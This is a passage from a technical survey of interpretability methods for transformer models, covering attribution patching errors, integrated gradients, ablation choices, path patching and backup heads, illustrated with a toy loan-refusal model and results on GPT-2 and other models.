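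(new weights − old weights) · gradient with respect to the weights.

In the example, the first factor for the favoured token would be the correct −0.4975. Making this correction for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

### Cancellation

Kramár and colleagues traced a second class of false negatives to components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the score directly and causes later components to subtract 2.8, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 7%, the estimate becomes 3 − 2.996 = 0.004, which is one fiftieth of the true effect.

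The proposed remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1. In a 12-layer model where the whole indirect effect runs through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 3. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.004. The combined score is 3.04/11, or about 0.28, so the neuron no longer disappears from the ranking. But the score has no sign, and it would have been about 0.28 even if the true effect had been 0.05, so it is useful for finding components but not for reporting how much they contributed.

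The evidence that cancellation is the cause is mixed. Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons whose estimates GradDrop improved most. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, well above the median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, as cancellation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain it, though effects along two indirect routes might have cancelled each other.

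Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, and GradDrop helps less when the estimates are averages over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both fixes for a single pair of prompts, as when an auditor has one refusal to explain. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention and the plain estimate for neurons. To bound what the ranking has missed, they suggest patching random subsets of the low-ranked components and comparing the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't.

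These tests concern how well the method ranks components, because Kramár and colleagues assumed that users would patch the top candidates afterwards. They did not measure how close the estimates are in size to the true effects. An auditor who reports an attribution patching score as "this head added 1.3 to the refusal" would be using the method for something they did not test.

### How large the errors are

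Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size of the errors. With d = c′ − c, they write

true change − estimate = ½ dᵀHd + remainder,

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the score and so describes how the gradient itself changes. Their reliability score divides the size of the first term by the size of the estimate. If it is near 1 or above, the omitted curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. In the attention example it comes to about 3, a clear warning. Adding the missing term moves the estimate only from −0.015 to −0.059, however, because a change of 6 is too large for a second-order approximation. Zhang and Wang deal with such cases by splitting the change into several steps and correcting each one.

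Zhang and Wang found that, in three families of models, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature of the nonlinear function inside the patched neuron, and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Proper corrections reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. But each correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes per step, whereas patching the component directly takes one forward pass and leaves no error. For a short list of suspicious components, the exact measurement seems preferable.

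Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use their computing time to run exact patches on some components, then use the results to correct the remaining estimates. This works because the error can be concentrated in a few components (four carried 80% of it in an illustration on GPT-2) and because many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. The median error in a small measured sample can therefore serve as a correction for the rest. This correction lowered the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

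The errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over thousands of applications doesn't remove them. A risk department that averages uncorrected estimates could therefore get a very stable but systematically biased ranking. For average effects on factual prompts, corrections learned from a separate set of prompts cut the error by 75 to 79%.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient at one point can miss what happens between the reference and the actual state. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for input features, average it along the way. The same derivation works for components. Let F be the function that takes the outputs c₁, …, cₙ of the chosen components and returns the score, and let r₁, …, rₙ be their references. Move all the outputs together along a straight line,

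cᵢ(t) = rᵢ + t(cᵢ − rᵢ), with t going from 0 to 1,

and let gᵢ(t) be the gradient with respect to component i at each point. The component's contribution is

IGᵢ = (cᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(t) dt.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As t increases, the score changes at the rate

dF/dt = (c₁ − r₁) · g₁(t) + … + (cₙ − rₙ) · gₙ(t).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the score at the actual state minus the score at the reference on the left, and the sum of the contributions on the right.

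In the saturation example, the path runs from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. In practice, the auditor replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the contributions within 5% of the true difference in output, and they advise checking the sum and adding points if the error is too large.

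Integrated gradients are unnecessary when only one component changes along the path. By completeness, that component's integrated gradient must equal the whole change in the score, which is the exact effect of patching it and can be measured with one more forward pass. Integrated gradients are worth the extra computation when several components change at once and the auditor wants to divide the joint change among them.

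### Components that depend on each other

The proof treats the outputs as inputs to F that can vary independently, but in a transformer the later outputs depend on the earlier ones. The auditor has to decide how to handle this dependence, and the toy model has at least three options. All three start from a reference where A and C are off.

| How B behaves along the path | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
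| Stays off | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Responds to A, as part of F | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Responds to A, with its own share | 4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |

Completeness holds in every row. The sums differ because the reference score depends on whether B, the backup, responds when A is off. The score is 4 if B responds and 0 if it stays off. In the last row, B gets −4 because it goes from on to off as A comes on. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) derives this version for an intermediate layer of a network. The input moves along a path, the network computes the layer's units from the input at each point, and each unit's contribution is the integral of its gradient times its rate of change.

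The claim that contributions "sum to the total" is incomplete unless the auditor specifies which total. For a real model, a safe choice is to take components from one layer at a time, hold the incoming residual stream fixed, and let all later layers recompute their outputs. The contributions then sum to the effect of replacing all of that layer's outputs at once.

### Dependence on path and reference

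The straight line is one of many possible paths. In the earlier example of x₁ times x₂, with both references at 0, the straight path gives each factor half the credit. If x₁ moves first, the product stays at 0 until x₂ starts to move, so x₂ gets all the credit, and the reverse happens if x₂ moves first. Integrated gradients therefore involve no order of entry, but a different path can make the credit depend on order. Averaging over all the one-at-a-time paths gives the Shapley value, a related method from game theory.

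In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied integrated gradients inside each layer of BERT, to the attention and the MLP separately. They measured how far each module's output vector moved, rather than the change in a target score. They then checked whether the two modules' combined contributions agreed with those for the whole layer. The result depended mainly on the reference chosen for the attention module, and the MLP's reference made little difference.

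For attention, Suzuki and colleagues' best reference replaced every token's vector with that of the token whose output they were explaining. That token is then identical to its reference, so its contribution to its own output is always zero, even though a token's output often depends on its own vector. They replaced the zero with an estimate from another reference or from the attention weights, then rescaled the contributions to restore their sum. Completeness alone therefore doesn't make each contribution meaningful.

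### Which axioms hold

The table takes the outputs of one layer's components as the inputs to F.

| Axiom | Gradient times difference from reference | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No | Yes |
| Null player | Weaker form only | Weaker form only |
| Symmetry | Weaker form only | Weaker form only |
| Additivity | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity | No | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes |

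Both methods satisfy additivity because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. They also satisfy implementation invariance because they use only the gradients of F, which are the same for every network that computes F.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients satisfy versions of null player and symmetry defined for functions. A variable that F never depends on gets zero credit, and two variables that can swap places in F without changing it get equal credit if their values and references are equal. But integrated gradients can violate the game-theoretic versions of these axioms, which compare only sets of components, each fully on or fully off.

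Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), where both variables have a reference value of 0 and their actual values are 1 and 3. Changing either variable alone leaves the minimum at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so the two are interchangeable in every set of changes. Integrated gradients nevertheless gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller variable all along the straight path from the reference values to the actual ones. Shapley values give each variable ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

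Integrated gradients can also give credit to a null player. The function x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ is 0 whenever both variables are 0 or 1, so neither variable changes the value of any set. But integrated gradients give −1/6 to x₁ and +1/6 to x₂, because the function is above zero partway along the path. For components, this would mean giving credit for behaviour in states that blend two real ones and may never occur in the model.

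Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight path is the only one that treats symmetric variables equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers four other sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attributions. One set combines completeness, linearity, zero attribution for irrelevant variables, and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. An auditor can still use axioms to defend integrated gradients, but only by accepting a particular set of them.

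### When softmax hides an influence

Edin and colleagues describe a problem that neither exact patching nor a better approximation of it can solve. For example, a head might put weight 0.49 on each of two tokens that carry the same information and 0.02 on a third that carries none. If the auditor suppresses the raw attention score of either informative token, the softmax moves nearly all of its weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. The auditor has to suppress both to see that the head relies on them. In the loan assistant, this could happen if an application states the income twice.

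The gradient with respect to the raw attention score aⱼ shows why. Let sⱼ be token j's attention weight and hⱼ the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight. Edin and colleagues derive

gradient with respect to aⱼ = sⱼ × the sum over other tokens k of sₖ(hⱼ − hₖ).

If h is 1 for the two informative tokens and 0 for the third, the first two cancel each other, and the result is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01. The weight itself has a gradient of 1.

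Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), changes backpropagation in three ways. It computes the softmax gradient using weights from a higher temperature, which are more even. At their temperature of 2, the weights in the example become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the product rises from 0.01 to 0.04, ignoring a constant factor. GIM also freezes σ and divides the gradient by 2 wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. This division corrects the 360 in the earlier example to 180, but Edin and colleagues concede that it is crude for single components, because a head's output may affect the query much more than the key.

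Edin and colleagues found such hidden influences in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and the data. The temperature change brought the gradient closer to the effect of suppressing the two largest attention scores together, but it helped less in practice than the other changes, at least for input tokens. On a question-answering data set, they measured how much five models' predictions suffered without the highest-scoring tokens. Leaving out the division by 2 lowered this measure by 0.24 to 0.50, while leaving out the temperature change lowered it by at most 0.06 and raised it for two of the models.

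GIM also estimates a different quantity, the effect of suppressing the two scores together. The exact effect of suppressing only one of them really is almost zero. Edin and colleagues say that the right choice depends on whether the alteration under study would affect several attention scores at once. GIM assumes that it always would, an assumption they call naive. This makes GIM unsuitable for finding out what removing one head would do, but it is probably the right method for checking whether the model relied on the income at all.

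### Gradient size and ablation in small models

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with ablation in transformers small enough to test every component. Each model had four layers, with four heads and one MLP per layer, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained the models to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Nine models learned reversal and ten learned sorting, each from a different random start.

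For every component, Ye computed a gradient score and the fall in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average. The rankings by these two measures had an average correlation of 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting, where individual models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zeros instead gave similar average correlations, 0.73 on reversal and 0.34 on sorting.

On the sorting task, the disagreements depended on the layer. Heads in the second layer often had large gradients, but removing them one at a time did little damage. Ye called such components "Gradient Bloats". Heads in the last layer often had small gradients, but removing them did a lot of damage, and Ye called these "Hidden Heroes". The typical gradient was more than three times larger in the second layer than in the last, so a component's layer affected its rank regardless of what the component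 did.

However, the study does not test gradient times activation or attribution patching. Ye's gradient score is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's parameters, scaled by how many parameters it has. It measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. It has no sign and no reference value, and it does not account for how far the component's output is from any alternative. The results are a good reason not to rank components by the size of their parameter gradients, which is a common way to decide what to prune from a network. They provide little evidence about the estimates that Kramár and colleagues studied.

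Ye attributes the mismatch on sorting to redundancy. Removing the overvalued components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but 14 is the joint loss divided by the average single loss. If the losses added up, removing k components would lower accuracy by k times the average, so the joint loss is 14/k times the sum of the single losses. Ye classified 35 heads as overvalued across the ten sorting models, an average of 3.5 per model, and for a group of that size the ratio would be about 4. In one model, the joint loss was 14 points and the average single loss was 9, so removing the components together did less damage than the sum of their single losses.

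A factor of 4 would still be evidence of redundancy in most of the models, but it also makes the label "bloat" doubtful. In Ye's separate test on sorting, removing the top two overvalued components lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, and removing the top two undervalued ones lowered it by 13.9, with large variation between models. The models did need the components with large gradients as a group, even though they could usually do without any one of them.

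## Replacing a component and measuring the change

Gradients estimate what would happen if a component's output changed, whereas ablation replaces the output and measures the result. The measurement is exact, but only for the replacement the auditor chose. Another replacement can give a very different number for the same component.

### The procedure

An ablation takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the score.
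2. Run it again as far as the component, and overwrite the component's output with a reference value.
3. Let every later component recompute its output from the altered stream.
4. Subtract the new score from the original one.

A positive difference means that the component supported "deny" in this run. Because later components may respond, the difference is a total effect.

Code meant to remove an attention head can easily fail to do so. GPT-2's code stacks the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies the stack by one matrix, so removing a head means overwriting its slice before the multiplication. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size afterwards. This didn't remove the head, because by then every entry mixes contributions from all the heads. Huang compared the two versions on a task where GPT-2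 small has to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

### Five replacements

Let c(x) be the component's output on prompt x. These are the common replacements:

| Ablation | What replaces c(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
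| Zero | A vector of zeros | What if the component did not exist? |
| Mean | The average of c over a set of prompts | What if it always wrote its typical output? |
| Resample | c(x′), for a random prompt x′ | What if it had responded to some other prompt? |
| Counterfactual | c(x*), for a prompt x* that matches x except in one respect | What if it had missed this one detail? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average | How well could the model do without the component's information? |

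Counterfactual ablation is a form of patching. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses zero and mean ablation to shrink models. The paper notes that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, and mean ablation to replacing it with a fixed vector.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the difference precise by splitting a head's output into its mean and its variation around the mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If the head in the earlier example, which adds 3 to the score on every application, always writes the same vector, it has a direct effect of 3 under zero ablation and no effect under mean ablation.

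The toy model shows the same dependence. Suppose component C is on for half of all applications, including the one under audit. Zero ablation of C lowers the score by 2. Mean ablation sets c to ½ and lowers the score by 1. Resampling lowers it by 2 or 0, depending on the draw, and by 1 on average. Patching from a matched application where C is also on does not change the score. Mean ablation and the resampling average agree here only because the score is linear in c.

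Replacing a component's output with an average can also leave in information that the replacement was meant to remove. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) averages each token position separately, but its prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the average there would have been that prompt's own output. To avoid this, the paper pools the late positions. The problem would be worse for loan applications, which vary much more in length.

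Li and Janson call zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation "total" because the replacement doesn't depend on the prompt. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, since the replacement comes from a matched prompt that shares most of its words with the original. Constructing a suitable match is easy when the two prompts differ in a name or an income figure, but much harder for a broad behaviour such as caution.

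### States the model never meets

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a trained model. The mean isn't necessarily a better replacement, because a head's outputs could lie on a circle, and their mean would then be the centre, which the head never outputs. A resampled output is one the head did produce, but it may not fit the rest of the run.

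*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example of patching single coordinates. Two ordinary states lie on the edge of a disc of radius r, at (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. Li and Janson argue that almost every intervention produces an unfamiliar combination of this kind, because components' outputs nearly determine one another.

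How a state affects the result matters more than whether the state is unfamiliar. Li and Janson say an ablation can do damage by deletion, which removes information the model needed, or by "spoofing", which inserts false or conflicting information. Suppose a classifier must tell two inputs apart and relies entirely on one component. If the component's information were merely missing, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the auditor instead inserts the component's ordinary output from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

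Grant and colleagues call a departure from normal states harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model never uses on natural inputs. An intervention could then produce the expected answer by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which of 1.4 million interventions relied on a planted pathway. Measuring the distance from the altered state to the nearest natural state didn't help identify these interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than other successful interventions.

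Such successes seem to be rare in ordinary models. Liu and Chen looked for signs of them in the activity of later neurons, and found these signs in at most 0.8% of successful interventions on unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one method, which searches for a direction that changes the answer while avoiding the direction the model is known to use. Such a search is much more likely to find odd pathways than replacing one head is. Their test is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal, so the true rate in GPT-2 and Pythia could be higher than 0.8%.

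Comparing an intervention with others gives better evidence than measuring how far the altered states are from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered states in the model Gemma 3 stayed within the natural range of length and direction. This alone is weak reassurance, given Liu and Chen's evidence. But the study also found that disturbances of similar size had very different effects at different positions, which general disruption would not explain.

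### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's method is meant to isolate deletion. They ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component, and replace the output by the constant

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(prediction with c(x) replaced by a, original prediction).

The average is over the prompts in the task. L is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. No formula gives a*, so gradient descent estimates it, starting from the mean output and leaving the model's weights fixed.

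No total ablation does less damage than replacement with a*, the constant with the smallest loss. If the replacement is random but independent of the prompt, its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value it includes. Any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation therefore can't come from missing information, since a* removes just as much. Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss to spoofing.

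One study compared the methods on the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". It measured the loss after replacing each of the 156 heads and MLPs, one at a time. It treated counterfactual ablation, with random other names in the matched prompt, as the best of the existing methods.

| Replacement | Average loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
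|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

The counterfactual mean is the average output over the matched prompts. Zero ablation does about 17 times as much damage as optimal ablation on average, and ranks the components quite differently from the counterfactual method. For the median component, the optimal loss is 11% of the zero-ablation loss, 33% of the mean-ablation loss and 89% of the counterfactual loss. So the counterfactual and optimal losses are close for about half the components, and the large gap between their averages comes from the others.

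Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may leave some spoofing, because a component that always conveys strong information may have no neutral value. The optimized constant could also activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task, though they consider this unlikely for complex tasks. The method needs a population of prompts because, for a single refusal, the best constant would be the component's actual output, and every component would score zero. An auditor can fit the constant on many applications and then apply it to one, but it is guaranteed to do the least damage only on average. The loss also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish components that supported the refusal from those that opposed it.

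### How much the choice matters in practice

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a published circuit for the indirect-object task by replacing everything outside it. The circuit seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour less well with resampled outputs than with mean outputs. The result also depended on whether the researchers replaced whole components or only the connections between them.

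Much of this evidence comes from GPT-2, which may be an unusually bad case. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most relevant to various grammatical rules and measured the drop in accuracy. The drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations were almost exactly zero in the first five, which made the two replacements nearly the same, but were often not close to zero in GPT-2. An auditor can check for this difference with little compute by calculating the component's mean output before choosing a replacement.

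Zero and mean ablation also gave similar results for heads in a newer model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads of Llama-3.1-8B and reports that performance on school mathematics problems dropped by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. Removing five random heads lowered performance by only about 6%. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP of GPT-2 small ranked highest for factual recall under either replacement, but the effect sizes differed. By contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads, and it treats the results only as evidence about complete removal. The top of the ranking therefore seems fairly robust to the choice of replacement when the effects are large, but a statement such as "this head added 1.3 to the refusal" needs to specify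 the replacement used as its reference.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, lists the metric among the choices that researchers often leave implicit. Suppose an ablation lowers the score from 6 to 2. The odds of "deny" fall from about 400:1 to about 7:1, but the decision is still "deny", so an auditor who counts reversed decisions would record no effect.

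In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of a set of additions. Accuracy could not fall any lower on the additions, and on copying the model's confidence could change a lot without changing accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer still changed in both tasks. García-Carrasco and colleagues use KL divergence, which works for any task with a one-token answer. But it compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so a component that only makes the model less likely to write "unfortunately" would count as important even if it left "deny" and "approve" equally likely.

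Huang also compared the selected heads with random ones. Replacing the top five, chosen on half of the copying examples, lowered the log-probability on the other half by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But in a larger run, the heads' effect on copying was not significantly larger than their effect on addition (p = 0.274). So the five heads clearly matter, though it is unclear whether they matter for copying in particular or for almost anything the model does.

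### Patching in both directions

Counterfactual ablation can go in either direction between a clean run, on the refused application, and a corrupted run, on a matched application with a higher income. Inserting a component's corrupted output into the clean run, often called noising, tests whether its clean output was necessary for the refusal. Denoising inserts the component's clean output into the corrupted run to test whether that output is sufficient to bring the refusal back.

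The two tests disagree even for simple logical functions. Suppose two components are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the score is either their AND (1 only if both are 1) or their OR (1 if at least one is 1).

| Gate | Corrupt one component in the clean run | Restore one component in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Score falls from 1 to 0: effect 1 | Score stays at 0: effect 0 |
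| OR | Score stays at 1: effect 0 | Score rises from 0 to 1: effect 1 |

Each component of an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, while each component of an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary. An auditor who only corrupts components of the clean run, one at a time, would report that neither component of the OR gate contributed.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two directions to interaction, which they calculate as follows:

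interaction = clean score − clean score with one component corrupted − corrupted score with that component restored + corrupted score.

This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, so its sign is evidence of how the component works with the others. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the interaction was negative for a head that copies the right name to the output and has backups. It was positive for a head that steers later heads away from the repeated name. Noising undervalued the backups, while denoising assigned almost no contribution to heads that detect the repetition, because these are useful only when other heads are also active.

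The disagreement extends beyond special cases. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealized model, that success in patching and damage from ablation depend on different quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

Denoising also tests only a limited form of sufficiency. In the corrupted run, the rest of the model is still processing a loan application and about to write "approve" or "deny". A head that restores the refusal there would not produce one on its own in an unrelated prompt. The percentage of the score recovered can also mislead. If the score is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, a patch that just disrupts the model and makes both answers equally likely moves the score to 0, which looks like recovering half of the refusal.

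### Direct effects, indirect effects and single paths

The auditor isolates the direct effect by holding the later components at their original outputs. To isolate the indirect effect, the auditor lets the later components receive the replacement as input, but puts the component's original output back into the final sum.

In the toy model, removing A with b held at 0 lowers the score from 6 to 2, a direct effect of 4. If B's input is computed as if A were off, but A's output stays in the final sum, then a and b are both 1 and the score rises to 10, an indirect effect of −4. The two effects cancel, so A's total effect is 0. In a real model, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, because normalization and other nonlinear steps combine them.

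Path patching narrows the change further, to a chosen route between components. A later component's input includes the sum of all earlier outputs, so the auditor can subtract the old output and add the new one in that input alone, leaving the original output in every other component's input. This can show whether a head that processes the income field influences the refusal through one later head. The drawback is that there are far more routes to test than components. Li and Janson count 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small but 32,491 connections, partly because each head uses every earlier output three times, for its queries, keys and values.

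Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, show how much a head's description can depend on the route. A successor head makes the next item in a sequence a more likely prediction, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". In 128 passages of ordinary text, they found where ablating such a head in Pythia-1.4B made the prediction worse, then calculated the share of the total harm from places where the model needed the next item in a sequence.

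| Effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

The choice between direct and indirect effect changes the share about sixfold, while the choice of replacement changes it by a few points. The head mostly continues sequences when judged by its direct effect, but when judged by its indirect effect it does more for predictions that need a larger number or a repeated word, with shares of 12% and 9% under mean ablation. The direct and indirect shares are taken from separate totals, so they don't show that the direct effect itself is six times as large.

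Descriptions of the procedure also need checking. The main text of *Successor Heads* defines the direct effect using the steps that the appendix gives for the indirect effect, which end by restoring the original output. The appendix's definitions match the usual meaning of the terms.

### Why single removals do not add up

In the toy model, with zero as the reference and later components free to respond, removing one component at a time gives:

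- A: the backup B switches on, and the score stays at 4(0 + 1) + 2 = 6. The effect is 0.
- B: it was already off, so the effect is 0.
- C: the score falls to 4, so the effect is 2.

The single effects sum to 2, but removing all three components lowers the score from 6 to 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of replacing a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. Removing both A and B lowers the score by 4, while removing either one alone leaves it unchanged, so their interaction is 4. All the other interactions are 0, so the total is 0 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 6.

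The interactions can also be negative. In the earlier example of x₁ times x₂, each factor has an effect of 1 and their joint effect is also 1, so the single effects sum to 2 and the interaction is −1. In real models, patching more components can even have a smaller effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by about 4.7 when they patched the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, but by only 3.68 when they patched all 144 heads.

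Single ablation therefore fails completeness, but with a fixed reference it meets the other five axioms. A component that never changes any set's value gets 0, and two interchangeable components get equal effects, as A and B do here. The change in a sum of two scores is the sum of the changes. If only one component differs from its reference and the scores differ, that component gets a nonzero effect. The calculation uses only the function from component outputs to the score. Optimal ablation also fails additivity, because the constant that minimizes the sum of two losses may not minimize either one. Single ablation does satisfy completeness if the auditor measures only direct effects, with zero as the reference and σ frozen, because it is then direct logit attribution, which gives 4, 0 and 2 in the toy model.

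The order of ablation matters when components are removed one after another, but not when each ablation starts from the intact model. The pruning method of García-Carrasco and colleagues works backwards from the last layer and permanently removes each component whose ablation does little further damage. In the toy model, it would reach B first and remove it, because that does no damage. It would then keep A, because removing A as well would raise the damage from 0 to 4. A method that worked forwards would remove A and keep B.

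## Redundancy and self-repair

Removing A from the toy model leaves the score at 6, although A wrote 4 of those 6 units. The measured effect of zero is correct, because the backup B activates when A is removed and writes the same amount. But it doesn't mean that A had nothing to do with the refusal. Removing a component can also have no effect because an active duplicate does the same job, or because the final normalization scales up whatever remains.

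### Overdetermination and preemption

Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces to David Hume. In David Lewis's 1973 version, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. This test goes wrong when there is a spare cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. In the case called overdetermination, the rocks hit together and either one would have broken the bottle alone, so the breaking depends on neither throw. In the case called preemption, Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks the bottle, but the bottle would still have broken without her throw.

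The toy model is a case of preemption, with A as Suzy and B as Billy. Mueller classifies the backup heads found in real models the same way, and writes that single ablations would reveal the active cause and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup is partial, but if it is complete, as in the toy model, single ablations miss both.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality might help. Roughly, Halpern asks whether the effect depends on the cause while some other variables stay at the values they actually had. B was off, and if it stays off, removing A lowers the score from 6 to 2, so A counts as a cause. A's direct effect is calculated the same way. This approach doesn't help with two active duplicates, because holding one on hides the effect of removing the other. In that case, Halpern's theory treats the pair as the cause and each member as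 part of it.

When two active components in a transformer do the same job, their individual effects are harder to miss because the residual stream adds their outputs. Suppose a positive score means denial, two heads each write 4 towards "deny", and everything else contributes −2, for a score of 6. Removing either head lowers the score to 2, so both effects are visible. They are hidden only if something flattens the sum, such as a later neuron already near its maximum, or if the auditor counts only reversed decisions. Removing either head alone leaves the denial in place, but removing both lowers the score to −2 and produces an approval.

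In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of duplicate causes usually add up. Since then, Edin and colleagues have found many attention scores that mask each other's effects in the softmax, the problem GIM addresses. Ye's experiments removing components together from small sorting models also suggest redundancy, but they don't distinguish duplicates that are already active from backups that take over only after a removal.

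### Backup heads

The first well-documented backups were attention heads in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how the model performs the indirect-object task, which is to name the person who receives the object. Heads called name movers raise the output score of that person's name, and a few negative name movers lower it. Backup name movers normally contribute little to the answer, but they raise the name's score when the researcher disables the name movers.

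The table shows later measurements of how completely other components take over after the three main name movers are zero-ablated. It lists direct contributions to the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, before and after the ablation.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
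| Whole score | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The rows don't add up to the score because the score also includes the MLPs and the embedding. Removing heads that wrote 2.52 lowers the score by only 0.28. The backup heads gain 1.11, less than half of what the removal took away, and the other heads together gain 1.16. So the heads called "backup heads" do only part of the repair in this circuit.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offers a likely explanation for some of the remaining self-repair. The head it studies lowers a token's logit when earlier components already predict that token and it appears in the prompt. When the name movers are removed, such a head has less to suppress, so it lowers the logit less.

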